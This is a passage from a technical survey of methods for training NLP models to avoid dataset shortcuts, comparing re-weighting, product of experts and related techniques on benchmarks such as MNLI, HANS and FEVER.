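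*Revisiting the Dataset Bias Problem from a Statistical Perspective* (2024) uses the inverse weight, estimated with a biased classifier. Typical examples dominate the training data and have very small weights, so most of the main model's updates are tiny and it struggles to learn from them. The paper therefore starts with equal weights and gradually moves them to their final values. Another option is to draw examples in proportion to their weights, which keeps the loss on one scale but repeats the same few counterexamples. Uneven weights also reduce the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted examples that would be as informative, and the weights' influence can fade in large networks that train for long enough. Liu and colleagues found that adding a correction to the scores, which works much like a product of experts, worked better than re-weighting even when both methods had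 the true shortcut labels.

Amirkhani and Pilehvar (2021), in *Don't Discard All the Biased Instances*, object to shrinking the loss on typical examples at all. Doing so assumes that the main model will take the shortcut wherever the biased model does. They tested this assumption on MNLI and FEVER with two biased models, one that saw only part of the input and one with limited capacity. In about a third to a half of cases, the biased model failed to predict what the main model would do, and the two relied on clearly different parts of the input. They conclude that down-weighting wastes training data. The objection applies equally to a product of experts, where those examples have just as little effect on training.

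### Debiased focal loss

Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues proposed a stronger version of the weight alongside their product of experts. They call it debiased focal loss:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (1 - b_{i,y_i})^{\gamma} \log p_{i,y_i}$$

Debiased focal loss is named after focal loss, a 2017 method that shrinks the loss on examples the model already classifies well. The debiased version uses the biased model's probability instead of the main model's own. Setting $\gamma = 0$ gives ordinary training, and $\gamma = 1$ gives the basic weight. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues used $\gamma = 2$ by default, which gives weights of 0.01 and 0.90 in the worked example. The pushes become 0.004 and 0.36, so the second is about 90 times the first. When a dataset has several artifacts, they average the biased models' probabilities before computing the weight.

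In the two-label example, an exponent of 2 overcorrects. The weights 0.01 and 0.81 turn odds of 36 to 1 for contradiction into odds of 0.44 to 1, so the best solution would predict no contradiction even though "not" and the rest of the text both point to contradiction. A real network may not reach that solution, but in-distribution accuracy can still fall sharply. With re-weighting, InferSent, a sentence encoder older than BERT, fell from 84.2% to 73.5% on the SNLI test set while gaining 4.1 points on the hard subset. With the product of experts, it gained slightly more on the hard subset (4.8 points) and lost much less on the full test set (3.9 points). Re-weighting lowered BERT's accuracy by only about one point on the full test set and raised it by 2.5 points on the hard subset, a larger gain than with the product of experts.

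On HANS, BERT scored 69.3% with the default exponent, $\gamma = 2$, about the same as the 69.2% Clark and colleagues had reported with the basic weight. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues then tried five exponents between 0.5 and 4. The best, $\gamma = 3$, raised the score to 72.0% but lowered MNLI accuracy from 84.0% to 82.8%. They chose this exponent by its HANS score, to match how Clark and colleagues had tuned the learned mixin, so the extra gain is probably overstated.

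### Balancing phrases in FEVER

Schuster and colleagues compute weights without a biased model. Their method counts how often each short phrase, or n-gram, appears with each label in FEVER's claims, and looks for weights that even out the counts. Each example $i$ gets a weight of $1 + \alpha_i$, where $\alpha_i$ is positive. For a phrase $j$ and a label $c$, the weighted share of claims with that label is

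$$s_j^c = \frac{\sum_{i \,:\, j \in x_i,\; y_i = c} (1+\alpha_i)}{\sum_{i \,:\, j \in x_i} (1+\alpha_i)}$$

Before training the main model, they choose the values of $\alpha$ that minimise

$$\sum_j \max_c s_j^c + \lambda \lVert \alpha \rVert_2$$

The first term adds up the largest share for every phrase. With three labels, the largest share is at least one third, and it equals one third when the phrase gives no information about the label. The second term keeps the weights from growing too large.

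Since no weight is below one, the method increases the weight of counterexamples and never down-weights easy examples. Schuster and colleagues' re-weighting lowered the weighted share of "did not" claims that are *refuted* from 83% to 35%, and the share for "failed to" from 88% to 33%. If the *refuted* "did not" claims kept a weight of 1, the others would need an average weight of about 9 to bring the share down to 35%.

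With these weights, BERT's accuracy rose from 58.3% to 61.6% on the newly generated FEVER-Symmetric pairs and fell from 86.2% to 84.6% on the ordinary development data. The method suits FEVER because the artifacts there are mostly phrases in the claim. It cannot directly represent a shortcut such as word overlap, which depends on both sentences.

Some later papers do not distinguish between the two kinds of weight. Lyu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Feature-Level Debiased Natural Language Understanding*, credit Schuster and colleagues with the weight $1 - b_y$, and Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *DBR*, cite them for a method that first trains a biased model. A row labelled "re-weighting" in a results table can therefore refer to either kind.

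### Three artificial shortcuts

Clark and colleagues compared the methods on versions of MNLI to which they had added a known shortcut. They put one of the tokens "0", "1" or "2", each standing for a label, at the start of every hypothesis. The biased model saw only this token, and the main model was a recurrent network older than BERT. In the out-of-domain test set the token was random. They built three training sets:

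- Indicator: the token names the correct label 80% of the time.
- Excluder: the token names the correct label only 3% of the time, so it usually rules out one of the three labels.
- Dependent: in 80% of examples the token names the correct label with 90% probability, and a "0" at the end of the hypothesis marks these examples. In the other 20% the token is random, and the hypothesis ends in "1". The biased model never sees the end marker.

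The table gives percent accuracy on the out-of-domain test set. The last row is an upper bound from a model trained with random tokens.

| Training method | Indicator | Excluder | Dependent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 69.36 | 68.06 | 63.23 |
| Re-weighting | 75.44 | 70.36 | 69.81 |
| Product of experts | 76.27 | 77.33 | 71.85 |
| Learned mixin | 76.29 | 77.80 | 75.75 |
| Learned mixin with penalty | 76.77 | 77.90 | 75.79 |
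| Ordinary, with random tokens | 78.94 | 78.94 | 78.86 |

All the debiasing methods do well on Indicator. On Excluder, re-weighting recovers only 2.3 of the 10.9 points lost to the shortcut, while the product of experts recovers 9.3. Clark and colleagues attribute this to nearly uniform weights. The token usually rules out one label and leaves the other two equally likely, so on 97% of the examples the biased model gives the correct label a probability of about 0.485, and each example gets a weight of about 0.52. The other 3% are counterexamples, where the token names the correct label, and they get a weight of about 0.97. There are nearly 12,000 of them in a training set the size of MNLI, but each counts less than twice as much as one of the other examples.

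The product of experts does not have this problem because it uses all three of the biased model's probabilities, including the 0.03 for the excluded label. If the text gives no other clue, the best solution under the product gives each label one third, while the best solution under the basic weight gives the excluded label less than 0.06. Clark and colleagues describe the result as a general weakness of re-weighting, which needs at least some examples free of the shortcut. The formula for the weight also contributes, since an inverse weight would make each counterexample count about 16 times as much as a typical example and would, in principle, have the same best solution as the product.

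The same thing probably happened in their question-answering experiment. On SQuAD with misleading sentences, their biased model gave every word in a sentence the same score, so it rarely gave the correct word a high probability and the weights stayed close to one. Re-weighting scored 41.6, compared with 42.5 for ordinary training and 47.2 for the product of experts.

The Dependent experiment produced the over-correction described earlier, with the end marker playing the role of the telephone conversation. The first token is right about 79% of the time overall, so the biased model gives its label a probability of about 0.79 on every example. This is too low for the 80% of examples with the marker, where the true figure is 0.9, and far too high for the rest, where it is one third. If the text contains no other clue, the main model's best probability for the token's label is 0.55 in the first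 group and 0.06 in the second. Most hypotheses do contain other clues, so the measured average in the second group was higher, at 22.5%. The learned mixin set $g$, the strength of the biased model's contribution, to about 1.91 in the first group and 0.00 in the second.

### Confidence regularisation

Re-weighting and the product of experts both leave the main model with little to learn from the examples that the shortcut solves. Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Mind the Trade-off*, wanted it to keep learning from them without becoming overconfident. Their method, confidence regularisation, changes the targets of training and gives every example the same weight:

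1. Train a biased model, and record the probability $\beta$ that it gives to the correct label of each training example.
2. Train a second model, called the teacher, with the same architecture as the main model and the ordinary loss. Record its probabilities $t$ for every training example.
3. Raise the teacher's probabilities to the power $1 - \beta$ and rescale them to add up to one.
4. Train the main model to match the resulting probabilities instead of the original labels.

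In symbols, the new target for label $k$ is

$$\tilde{t}_k = \frac{t_k^{\,1-\beta}}{\sum_j t_j^{\,1-\beta}}$$

Suppose the teacher gives the correct label 0.9 and the others 0.08 and 0.02. If the shortcut solves the example, with $\beta = 0.9$, the target becomes 0.41, 0.32 and 0.28. On a counterexample with $\beta = 0.05$, the target barely changes, to 0.89, 0.09 and 0.02. The main model learns which label is correct in both cases, but on the first example the loss penalises any probability above 0.41. If the main model already gives the correct label 0.6, this loss pushes that label's score down by about 0.19, whereas re-weighting would push it up by 0.04.

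With BERT and a biased model based on word overlap, accuracy on HANS rose from 61.1% to 69.1%, and MNLI accuracy stayed at 84.3%. The product of experts did about as well on HANS (69.2%) but lost 1.6 points on the MNLI test set. Without the change to the teacher's probabilities, the main model still scored 64.4% on HANS, so some of the gain came from learning from a teacher. When Utama and colleagues instead kept the original labels and weighted each example's loss by the softened probability of the correct label, the main model scored 65.3%.

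Confidence regularisation was much weaker on paraphrase identification. On the PAWS pairs that share their words but differ in meaning, it raised BERT's accuracy from 9.8% to 19.8%, while the product of experts reached 49.9%. On the true paraphrases, however, the product of experts lowered accuracy from 96.9% to 71.0%, while confidence regularisation kept it at 91.0%. Utama and colleagues attribute the difference to the amount of bias in QQP. Their biased model solved almost 80% of the training examples, and it gave the correct label a probability above 0.8 on 53% of them, compared with 12% in MNLI. Most of the training targets were therefore close to uniform and carried little information about the task.

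Such comparisons depend on which biased model is used. Lyu and colleagues used the same one, a very small BERT, for all three methods, with BERT-base as the main model. The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over several runs.

| Training method | MNLI | HANS | FEVER | FEVER-Symmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.2 | 61.2 | 87.1 | 56.5 |
| Re-weighting | 82.6 | 66.2 | 83.5 | 61.6 |
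| Product of experts | 81.6 | 67.3 | 82.2 | 62.2 |
| Confidence regularisation | 84.2 | 64.9 | 85.3 | 59.7 |

Methods that did better on the challenge sets lost more on the ordinary data. The product of experts had the largest gain and the largest loss, as its stronger emphasis on counterexamples would suggest, but its lead over re-weighting on HANS and FEVER-Symmetric is about the size of the variation between runs.

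### Weighting by the biased model's confidence

Mathew's 2026 paper on SNLI, which calls its method a product of experts, uses a different weight from all of these. It depends on the biased model's highest probability, whichever label that belongs to:

$$w_i = \frac{1}{(\max_k b_{i,k})^{\lambda} + \epsilon}$$

Here $\lambda = 1.5$, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant. The training code then divides the weights by their average.

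Suppose a biased model gives "Nobody is sleeping" a probability of 0.9 for contradiction. The weight before averaging is about 1.2 whether or not contradiction is the correct label, compared with about 5.2 for an example on which the biased model is undecided. The method therefore reduces the influence of counterexamples, which provide the evidence against the shortcut, as much as that of examples the shortcut solves. Because the weight depends only on the input, it leaves the proportions of the labels for that input unchanged, so a main model flexible enough to fit the data has the same best solution as in ordinary training. The method can still change what a real model learns by giving more weight to examples whose hypotheses give little clue to the label.

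Mathew trained ELECTRA-small, a model with 14 million parameters, on all of SNLI. Test accuracy was 89.1%, compared with 89.3% for ordinary training. Agreement with a hypothesis-only model fell from 49.85% to 45.00%, which Mathew presents as reduced reliance on the shortcut. The drop is hard to interpret because the paper gives the hypothesis-only model's accuracy as 57.7% in some places and 45.8% in another, and a perfect classifier would agree with that model exactly as often as it is right. If 57.7% is correct, both main models agreed with the hypothesis-only model less often than a perfect classifier would. Both accuracy figures are well below the 67% to 69% that hypothesis-only classifiers had reached on SNLI in 2018.

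The evidence for robustness is thin. Mathew did not test on HANS or on SNLI's hard subset. The paper reports gains of 1.6 to 3.3 points on small sets of purpose-built examples. On 150 test pairs with negation and high word overlap, it reports an accuracy of 82.7% compared with 78.9%, a difference of about six pairs. It calls $\lambda = 1.5$ the best setting, but the caption of the graph comparing values of $\lambda$ describes the comparison as "simulated". The weights it lists for individual examples range from 0.27 to 2.74, a ratio of about 10, but its formula cannot produce a ratio above 5.2 with three labels.

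Li and colleagues' method decides how often to mask the words that most influence a prediction from the spread of the biased model's probabilities, without considering the correct label. The main model then learns to give similar predictions with and without those words. Ignoring the label does less harm here because every example keeps its full cross-entropy loss, so counterexamples count as much as in ordinary training.

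## Where does the biased model come from?

A product of experts and example re-weighting can only correct for what the biased model has learned. The main model can still learn any shortcut that the biased model misses. If the biased model learns part of the real task, the main model gets a weaker training signal for that part. In the first studies, researchers built the biased model by hand for a shortcut they already knew about. Later methods don't require knowing the shortcut in advance. They limit the biased model's size or training data so that it learns little besides shortcuts.

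### Models built for a known shortcut

He et al. compared three biased models for NLI. The hypothesis-only model is BERT fine-tuned without the premises. The bag-of-words model represents each sentence as the sum of its word vectors, so it includes every word of both sentences but not their order. The hand-made model uses the words the two sentences share, the words found only in the hypothesis, the proportion of shared words, whether "not" or "n't" appears, and the difference in length. The table gives accuracy in percent on the SNLI test set and the MNLI development set.

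| Biased model | SNLI | MNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Most frequent label | 34.2 | 35.4 |
| Hypothesis-only | 61.8 | 52.5 |
| Hand-made features | 76.7 | 65.4 |
| Bag of words | 81.2 | 66.1 |

The hypothesis-only model captures give-away words but not word overlap. The other two models can represent both shortcuts. Neither can distinguish "The doctor paid the actor" from "The actor paid the doctor", so word order remains for the main model to learn. The bag-of-words model must also have learned a good deal besides shortcuts, because its 81.2% on SNLI is only three points below the score of InferSent, which uses word order. He et al. accept this, noting that a bag of words still carries a lot of information about what a sentence could mean.

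For HANS, Clark and colleagues (2019) used a narrower biased model, a linear classifier with five features. The features are whether the hypothesis is a subsequence of the premise, whether all its words appear in the premise, the percentage that do, and the average and maximum distance in meaning between the words of the two sentences. They forced the classifier to give neutral and contradiction the same probability, so it could only separate entailment from the rest. None of the features concerns negation, so training with this biased model does not discourage the main model from using the "not" shortcut.

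Knowledge of the test set can also influence the design of a hand-made model. For SQuAD, Clark and colleagues scored each sentence of the passage by the words it shares with the question. They also built a version that ignores pronouns and numbers, because the misleading sentences in the challenge set never repeat the question's pronouns or numbers. The product of experts scored 47.2 with this version and 44.4 with the original, compared with 42.5 for ordinary training, so more than half of the gain came from knowing how the test was made.

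Even a model that sees only part of the input learns some legitimate signal. Karimi Mahabadi et al. point out that a hypothesis can contain information that NLI requires. An earlier method, which removed from the sentence representation whatever a hypothesis-only classifier could use, lowered accuracy on SNLI's hard subset. He et al. see the problem as the relation between a feature and the label, rather than the feature itself, since deleting "not" from a sentence would change its meaning.

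Partial-input models also miss some artifacts. In *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) gave a hypothesis-only model one word from the premise. Its accuracy on SNLI rose from 70.1% to 74.6%, so it solved about 15% of the pairs it had missed with the hypothesis alone. They count this as an artifact that the usual baseline cannot detect, although a single premise word can also be genuine evidence, as when "asleep" conflicts with a hypothesis about running. A high partial-input score also does not prove that a full model ignores the premise. In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (2022), full models largely succeeded on examples edited so that partial-input models fail.

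### The same model with less data

Finding shortcuts by hand requires a separate study of each dataset. In their paper on unknown biases, Utama and colleagues start from the observation that large pretrained models learn surface patterns first. To test this, they added a digit to the hypothesis in 30% of MNLI's training pairs. The digit matched the correct label in 60% to 90% of those pairs, depending on the version of the dataset. Early in training, BERT's accuracy was about 100% on test pairs where the digit matched the correct label and almost zero where it didn't.

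A model stopped this early works poorly as the biased model because its probabilities are too even. After one pass through 5,000 examples, BERT gave most of its predictions a probability of about 0.4, barely above the one third expected from guessing. Multiplying the main model's probabilities by nearly equal ones changes little. Three passes through 2,000 examples worked better. The resulting model was much more confident, and it scored 98% where the digit was right and 8% where it was wrong.

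Utama and colleagues build their biased model, which they call a shallow model, by fine-tuning a copy of the main model on a small random sample for several passes. They choose the sample size and the number of passes so that the shallow model is right on 60% to 70% of the training examples it has not seen, and more than 90% of its predictions have a probability above 0.9. This led to 2,000 examples and three passes for MNLI, and 500 examples and four passes for QQP. The rule uses only training data, which is an advantage over methods tuned on the challenge sets.

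The digit is an unusually easy shortcut, so natural shortcuts make a better test. Utama and colleagues trained ten shallow models on different samples of MNLI and tested them on development data that they had split with two hand-made models. The shallow models scored 79% to 85% on the pairs that an overlap model solves and 56% to 59% on the rest. On the split made with a hypothesis-only model, they scored 72% to 77% and 48% to 50%. The shallow models had thus picked up both shortcuts without being told about either. But guessing gives 33%, so they had also learned something that works where each shortcut fails, which could be another shortcut or part of the task. In one rare case, a shallow model never did better than guessing, which is easy to notice and to fix by drawing a new sample.

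### A smaller model with all the data

Sanh and colleagues use a small biased model and train it on the full training set. This weak learner, TinyBERT, has two layers and 4 million parameters, and reaches 67% accuracy on MNLI, compared with 84% for BERT-base. On HANS it gets 99.8% of the entailments right but only 0.4% of the non-entailments, so it answers *entailment* almost every time.

To see what TinyBERT had learned, 1,000 training examples that it got wrong with high confidence were sorted by hand. It had wrongly predicted contradiction in 46% of them, and nearly all of these had a negation word in the hypothesis (43% of the total). It had wrongly predicted entailment in 51%, and in most of these the two sentences had at least five words in common (43% of the total). For example, one premise describes Jon standing in silence, and the hypothesis is "Jon didn't say anything." The label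 is entailment, but TinyBERT predicted contradiction.

The finding for negation is convincing, but the one for overlap is weaker because two long sentences on the same subject can easily share five words. Sanh and colleagues also looked for shortcuts that earlier work had described, so their search could confirm known shortcuts more easily than reveal new ones. They did notice that words such as "dull" and "boring" often went with a prediction of contradiction.

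The size of the weak learner strongly affects the main model. Sanh and colleagues tried versions of BERT with 4.4 to 41.4 million parameters as weak learners. As the weak learner grew, the main model at first did better on HANS and slightly worse on MNLI. With the largest weak learner, the main model scored 28% on MNLI, below chance, and on HANS it got 97% of the non-entailments right but only 3% of the entailments. It had learned the reverse of the overlap shortcut. A stronger weak learner confidently classifies more of the training set correctly, so those examples have little influence on the main model, which then learns mostly from the weak learner's shrinking set of confident errors.

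### Keeping the biased model from learning too much

Several later designs try to prevent this collapse by training the two models together, so that the main model's progress limits what the biased model learns. One is the mixed-capacity ensemble that Clark and colleagues proposed in 2020, which relies on the biased model having less capacity than the main one. When they used the same architecture for both, the results were often worse than with no debiasing, and the supposedly biased model frequently did as well as the main one. For MNLI, their small model compares the words of the two sentences without regard to order. They had also tried building it on top of BERT's third or sixth layer, without success, possibly because even the lower layers can represent a great deal.

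They acknowledge that the approach assumes overly simple patterns will not hold outside the training data. Some do, however. For example, a question about a picture that starts with "How many" should have a number as its answer, and a small model will learn this. For picture questions, they therefore let the small model rule out very unlikely answers at test time and let the large model choose among the rest.

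Ghaddar, Langlais and colleagues (2021), in *End-to-End Self-Debiasing Framework for Robust NLU Training*, got useful results from an early layer of BERT. BERT-base has 12 layers, each of which takes the output of the one below as its input. They attached a small classifier with about half a million parameters to the third layer and used it as the biased model. The two models weight each other's examples. When the biased model gives the correct label a probability $b_y$ above 0.8, the main model's loss on that example is multiplied by $1 - b_y$, as in ordinary re-weighting. When the main model gives the correct label a probability $p_y$ below 0.5, the biased model's loss is multiplied by $p_y$, so examples that are still hard for the main model have less influence on the biased one. Ghaddar and colleagues also add random noise to the words that the biased classifier attends to most, which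 makes those words harder for the higher layers to use.

Removing the second weight made the biased model learn too much. Its training accuracy on FEVER rose from 70.8% to 85.7%, and the share of examples it solved with high confidence rose from 16% to 28%. One MNLI pair puts "his knees were bothering him" next to "He was in tip-top condition". Recognising the contradiction takes some understanding, yet the biased model gave the correct label a probability of 0.77 without the weight. With the weight, the probability was almost zero, so the main model could learn the example.

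Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple yet Effective Self-Debiasing Framework for Transformer Models*, tested whether early layers are more biased. They used QQP to train a classifier on the output of each BERT layer, and compared accuracy on question pairs whose word overlap agrees with the label and pairs whose overlap contradicts it. All layers did about equally well on the first group. Every layer did worse on the counterexamples, and the bottom five did worst. So the early layers capture the shortcut about as well as the late ones but capture less of the rest of the task, which makes them suitable as a biased model.

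Their method adds the early layer's representation to the top layer's before the final classifier during training, and leaves it out afterwards. Since that classifier multiplies its input by a matrix $W$, its scores are

$$W(h_{\text{early}} + h_{\text{top}}) + c = W h_{\text{early}} + (W h_{\text{top}} + c)$$

where $h_{\text{early}}$ and $h_{\text{top}}$ are the two representations and $c$ is a constant vector. Like DRiFt, this adds up scores and so is a product of experts in all but name. The difference is that the two experts share $W$, which keeps changing as the main model trains. A further variation appears in *BLIND* (2022), a method for social bias, where the biased model predicts whether the main model will succeed on an example instead of predicting the label.

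### Matching the model to the shortcut

A biased model that suits one shortcut may not suit another. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating Ensemble Methods for Model Robustness Improvement of Text Classifiers*, trained biased models of several sizes for each shortcut, using only training examples that show it. On MNLI pairs where every hypothesis word occurs in the premise but the label is not entailment, ordinary training scored 28.6%. A product of experts scored 38.9% with the usual logistic regression as the biased model, 45.3% with BERT-tiny, and about 37% with the two largest BERTs. For the claim-only shortcut in FEVER, however, BERT-base worked best.

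This is good evidence that the simplest possible classifier, though a common choice, is not always the right one. It is less useful as a method for choosing a biased model, because Zhao and colleagues chose each one by the main model's accuracy on counterexamples to the shortcut it captures, so a user must already know the shortcut and have labelled counterexamples. They also found that correcting for a shortcut absent from the test set can lower the score, as adding a biased model for negation sometimes did on HANS, which has no negation pairs.

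Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Bias Mitigation through Bias Experts in Natural Language Understanding*, attribute the biased model's flaws to its training objective rather than its size. A softmax makes the labels compete, so lowering one probability raises the others. A neutral sentence pair with neither negation nor much word overlap can therefore get a confident *neutral* prediction because nothing points to the other labels. A debiasing method would then treat the pair as solvable by a shortcut. On MNLI and FEVER, they found that a small model with the usual objective learned the shortcut examples more slowly, and began learning the counterexamples sooner, than one trained to answer yes or no for a single label.

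Their method has three steps:

1. Train a TinyBERT on all the labels as usual, and record the probability $q$ that it gives to the correct label of each example.
2. For each label, train a separate TinyBERT, called a bias expert, to decide whether an example has that label or not. Multiply the loss by $q^{\alpha}$ for examples with the label and by $(1-q)^{\alpha}$ for all others.
3. Apply a softmax to the experts' outputs, and use the result as the biased model in a product of experts, with some ordinary loss added.

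For NLI, $\alpha$ is set to 0.2, which makes the re-weighting mild. An entailment pair with $q = 0.9$ gets a weight of 0.98 in the entailment expert, and one with $q = 0.05$ gets 0.55. The weight for the other labels should stop the entailment expert from learning that "not" means "no entailment", because contradictions that "not" makes easy to predict count for less. It also raises the relative weight of overlapping pairs that are not entailments, which are evidence against the overlap shortcut the expert should learn. Even so, the main model scored highest on HANS with both changes, at 72.6%, compared with 70.0% with only the separate experts, 68.5% with only the weights, and 67.9% with neither. Splitting the labels cannot help on QQP, which has only two, and the gain over earlier methods was smallest there. The number of experts also grows with the number of labels.

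### Why the probabilities have to be right

The biased model must make the right mistakes and also be calibrated, because the product of experts multiplies its probabilities by the main model's. A calibrated model's probabilities match the frequencies in the data, so a label to which it gives 0.8 is correct 80% of the time. An overconfident biased model can reverse the main model's prediction, as in the earlier example with "not", while an underconfident one leaves part of the shortcut in place. For example, on MNLI pairs whose hypothesis words all occur in the premise, a calibrated overlap model would give entailment a probability of 0.89. If the biased model gives it only 0.70 and nothing else in a pair points either way, the main model's best probability for entailment is still 0.78.

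Xiong and colleagues proved a general version of this for two labels. Once the calibration error passes a threshold, the main model agrees less and less often with the prediction from the legitimate features as the error grows. The threshold is lower where the correct label is uncertain, as it often is in NLI. They also measured the error of four biased models by grouping predictions with similar probabilities and comparing each group's average probability with the actual frequency of the label. The table shows the average gap in percentage points before and after two corrections, temperature scaling and Dirichlet calibration. Dirichlet calibration fits a full matrix to the logarithms of the probabilities, so it can change which label has the highest probability.

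| Biased model | Uncorrected | Temperature scaling | Dirichlet calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim-only, FEVER | 7.11 | 6.23 | 1.73 |
| Overlap features, MNLI | 9.83 | 7.70 | 4.47 |
| Hypothesis-only, MNLI | 3.01 | 2.38 | 0.87 |
| Shallow model, MNLI | 7.41 | 3.07 | 1.45 |

The overlap and shallow models were overconfident, and correcting them raised the main model's accuracy on both MNLI and HANS. The hypothesis-only model was underconfident, and correcting it slightly lowered the main model's accuracy on MNLI, as the theory predicts. The improvements on HANS were mostly one to three points, about the size of the variation between runs, but they appeared for every method except the learned mixin. Results on images were inconsistent.

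Utama and colleagues choose their shallow model by a rule that selects for overconfidence. The rule requires more than 90% of predictions to have a probability above 0.9 but an accuracy of only 60% to 70%, whereas a calibrated model that confident would be right at least 84% of the time. Jeon and colleagues judge their experts by how much their confidence differs between shortcut examples and counterexamples, which also favours extreme probabilities. Such probabilities help sort examples into easy and hard, but a product of experts also needs the right size of correction, so it makes sense to train a confident model first and calibrate it afterwards.

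Calibrating the biased model does not help if it has learned the task. If it is a perfectly calibrated model of the full input, the main model has nothing to add and does best by giving every label the same probability.

### When the whole training set is small

The shallow model differs from the main model only in the number of training examples, 2,000 instead of 392,702. The architecture, pretraining and kind of examples are the same. Utama and colleagues in effect define a biased model as one trained on little data, and their experiments support this definition.

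This is a problem for anyone with only 2,000 labelled pairs. Ordinary fine-tuning on them produces the shallow model itself, and a product of experts would push a second copy away from everything the first had learned, including valid evidence. Few-shot fine-tuning is well within this range. The 2,000 MNLI examples come to about 670 per label and the 500 QQP examples to 250, while few-shot work uses a few dozen to a few hundred.

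Shrinking the biased model's sample further would restore a gap between the two models, but the smaller sample may not contain enough examples of the shortcut. Utama and colleagues give this explanation for the run that never did better than guessing. TinyBERT does not need a smaller sample, but its size limits it only while the training set is too large for it to memorise. A classifier with five overlap features is better suited to small training sets, because its features limit it however few examples there are. However, someone has to know the shortcut in advance, and it is hard to discover one from a few hundred examples.

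## How large are the gains when training data are plentiful?

Researchers developed both methods on large datasets, mainly MNLI. With the full MNLI training set, a product of experts or re-weighting usually raises BERT-base's accuracy on HANS from about 62% to between 66% and 70%. Accuracy on MNLI falls by anywhere from almost nothing to about four points. A model that relied only on the shortcut would always answer *entailment* and score 50% on HANS, so an ordinarily trained BERT-base does only about 12 points better.

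The table gives accuracy in percent for BERT-base trained on all of MNLI. The MNLI column uses the matched development set, except in the rows from Utama and colleagues' paper on confidence regularisation, which use the matched test set.

| Paper | Training method | MNLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clark and colleagues | Ordinary | 84.2 | 62.4 |
| | Re-weighting | 83.5 | 69.2 |
| | Product of experts | 83.0 | 67.9 |
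| | Learned mixin | 84.3 | 64.0 |
| Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues | Ordinary | 84.5 | 61.9 |
| | Product of experts | 84.2 | 66.3 |
| | Debiased focal loss | 84.0 | 69.3 |
| Utama and colleagues, confidence regularisation | Ordinary | 84.6 | 61.1 |
| | Product of experts | 83.0 | 69.2 |
| | Confidence regularisation | 84.7 | 69.1 |
| Utama and colleagues, unknown biases | Re-weighting | 81.4 | 68.6 |
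| | Product of experts | 80.7 | 68.5 |
| Sanh and colleagues | Ordinary | 84.5 | 62.4 |
| | Product of experts | 81.4 | 68.8 |
| | Product plus ordinary loss | 83.3 | 67.9 |
| Jeon and colleagues | Product with bias experts | 82.7 | 72.6 |

Neither product of experts nor re-weighting is consistently better. Re-weighting beat product of experts by 1.3 points in Clark and colleagues' experiments, and debiased focal loss beat it by 3 points in Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues' experiments. Re-weighting and product of experts tied when Utama and colleagues used a shallow biased model.

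Re-weighting also did little outside NLI. Clark and colleagues removed every question about a place from a question-answering training set, then tested on those questions. The product of experts raised the score from 41.2 to 44.4, while re-weighting lowered it to 40.1. The product of experts also raised the score on ordinary data, from 59.3 to 60.0, a rare case in which it did not lower that score.

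### The cost on ordinary test data

Utama and colleagues found that one product of experts lost accuracy on MNLI mostly on the examples that its biased model could solve. Adding the biased model's predictions back in after training restored BERT's original accuracy on MNLI, but also its poor score on HANS.

The size of the loss depends on how much of the task the biased model can do. He et al. trained BERT with DRiFt, their version of product of experts, using each of their three biased models in turn.

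| Biased model | SNLI test | MNLI development |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 90.8 | 84.5 |
| Hypothesis-only | 89.8 | 84.3 |
| Hand-made features | 86.5 | 81.7 |
| Bag of words | 84.7 | 82.1 |

Debiasing with the bag-of-words model, which gets 81% of SNLI right by itself, lowers BERT's accuracy there by six points. With the hypothesis-only model, which gets 62% right, the drop is one point. Two older main models fell much further with the bag-of-words model, from over 85% on SNLI to about 62%. He and colleagues' other baseline, which deletes the examples the biased model gets right, lowered accuracy even more.

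Some settings let a user choose a point on the trade-off between MNLI and HANS scores. Jeon and colleagues varied how long they trained their bias experts. The main model scored 83.8% on MNLI and 68.0% on HANS when the experts were trained for 2,000 steps, 83.3% and 71.0% when they were trained for 10,000 steps, and 82.7% and 72.6% when they were trained for the full three passes through the data.

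Debiasing can also lower a model's ordinary score by more than it raises its score on misleading examples. On SQuAD, Sanh and colleagues' product of experts lowered BERT's ordinary score from 88.7 to 83.1 and raised its score on passages with misleading sentences from 54.0 to 54.9. Adding some ordinary loss to the training objective gave scores of 86.5 and 56.8.

### The two halves of HANS

Overall accuracy on HANS is the average of the accuracies on entailments and non-entailments, so methods with nearly the same overall accuracy can differ widely in those two accuracies. The separate figures for Clark and colleagues' model come from Sanh and colleagues' paper.

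| Paper | Training method | Entailments | Non-entailments | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanh and colleagues | Ordinary | 98.1 | 26.7 | 62.4 |
| | Product of experts | 81.1 | 56.4 | 68.8 |
| | Product plus ordinary loss | 94.5 | 41.4 | 67.9 |
| Clark and colleagues | Product of experts | 64.7 | 71.2 | 67.9 |
| Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues | Product of experts | 96.0 | 36.6 | 66.3 |
| | Debiased focal loss | 90.0 | 48.5 | 69.3 |
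| Jeon and colleagues | Product with bias experts | 93.5 | 51.8 | 72.6 |

Compared with ordinary training, Sanh and colleagues' product of experts got about 4,450 more of the 15,000 non-entailments right, but about 2,550 more of the 15,000 entailments wrong. Part of the improvement therefore comes from answering *non-entailment* more often, which leaves open whether the gains reflect real skill.

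The two models that scored 67.9% overall behave quite differently. Clark and colleagues' model answered *non-entailment* on about 53% of the pairs, and Sanh and colleagues' model on about 23%. The second would be better for someone who needs a model that seldom rejects a true entailment.

The gains are also uneven across the three rules that HANS tests. In Sanh and colleagues' experiments, the product raised accuracy on non-entailments from 52% to 75% for lexical overlap, from 18% to 54% for constituents and from 10% to 36% for subsequences. Even the debiased BERT therefore misjudged most subsequence non-entailments, such as "The doctor near the actor danced" and "The actor danced". Accuracy on subsequence non-entailments was 15% with Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues' product and 26% with the bias experts.

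### Other challenge sets

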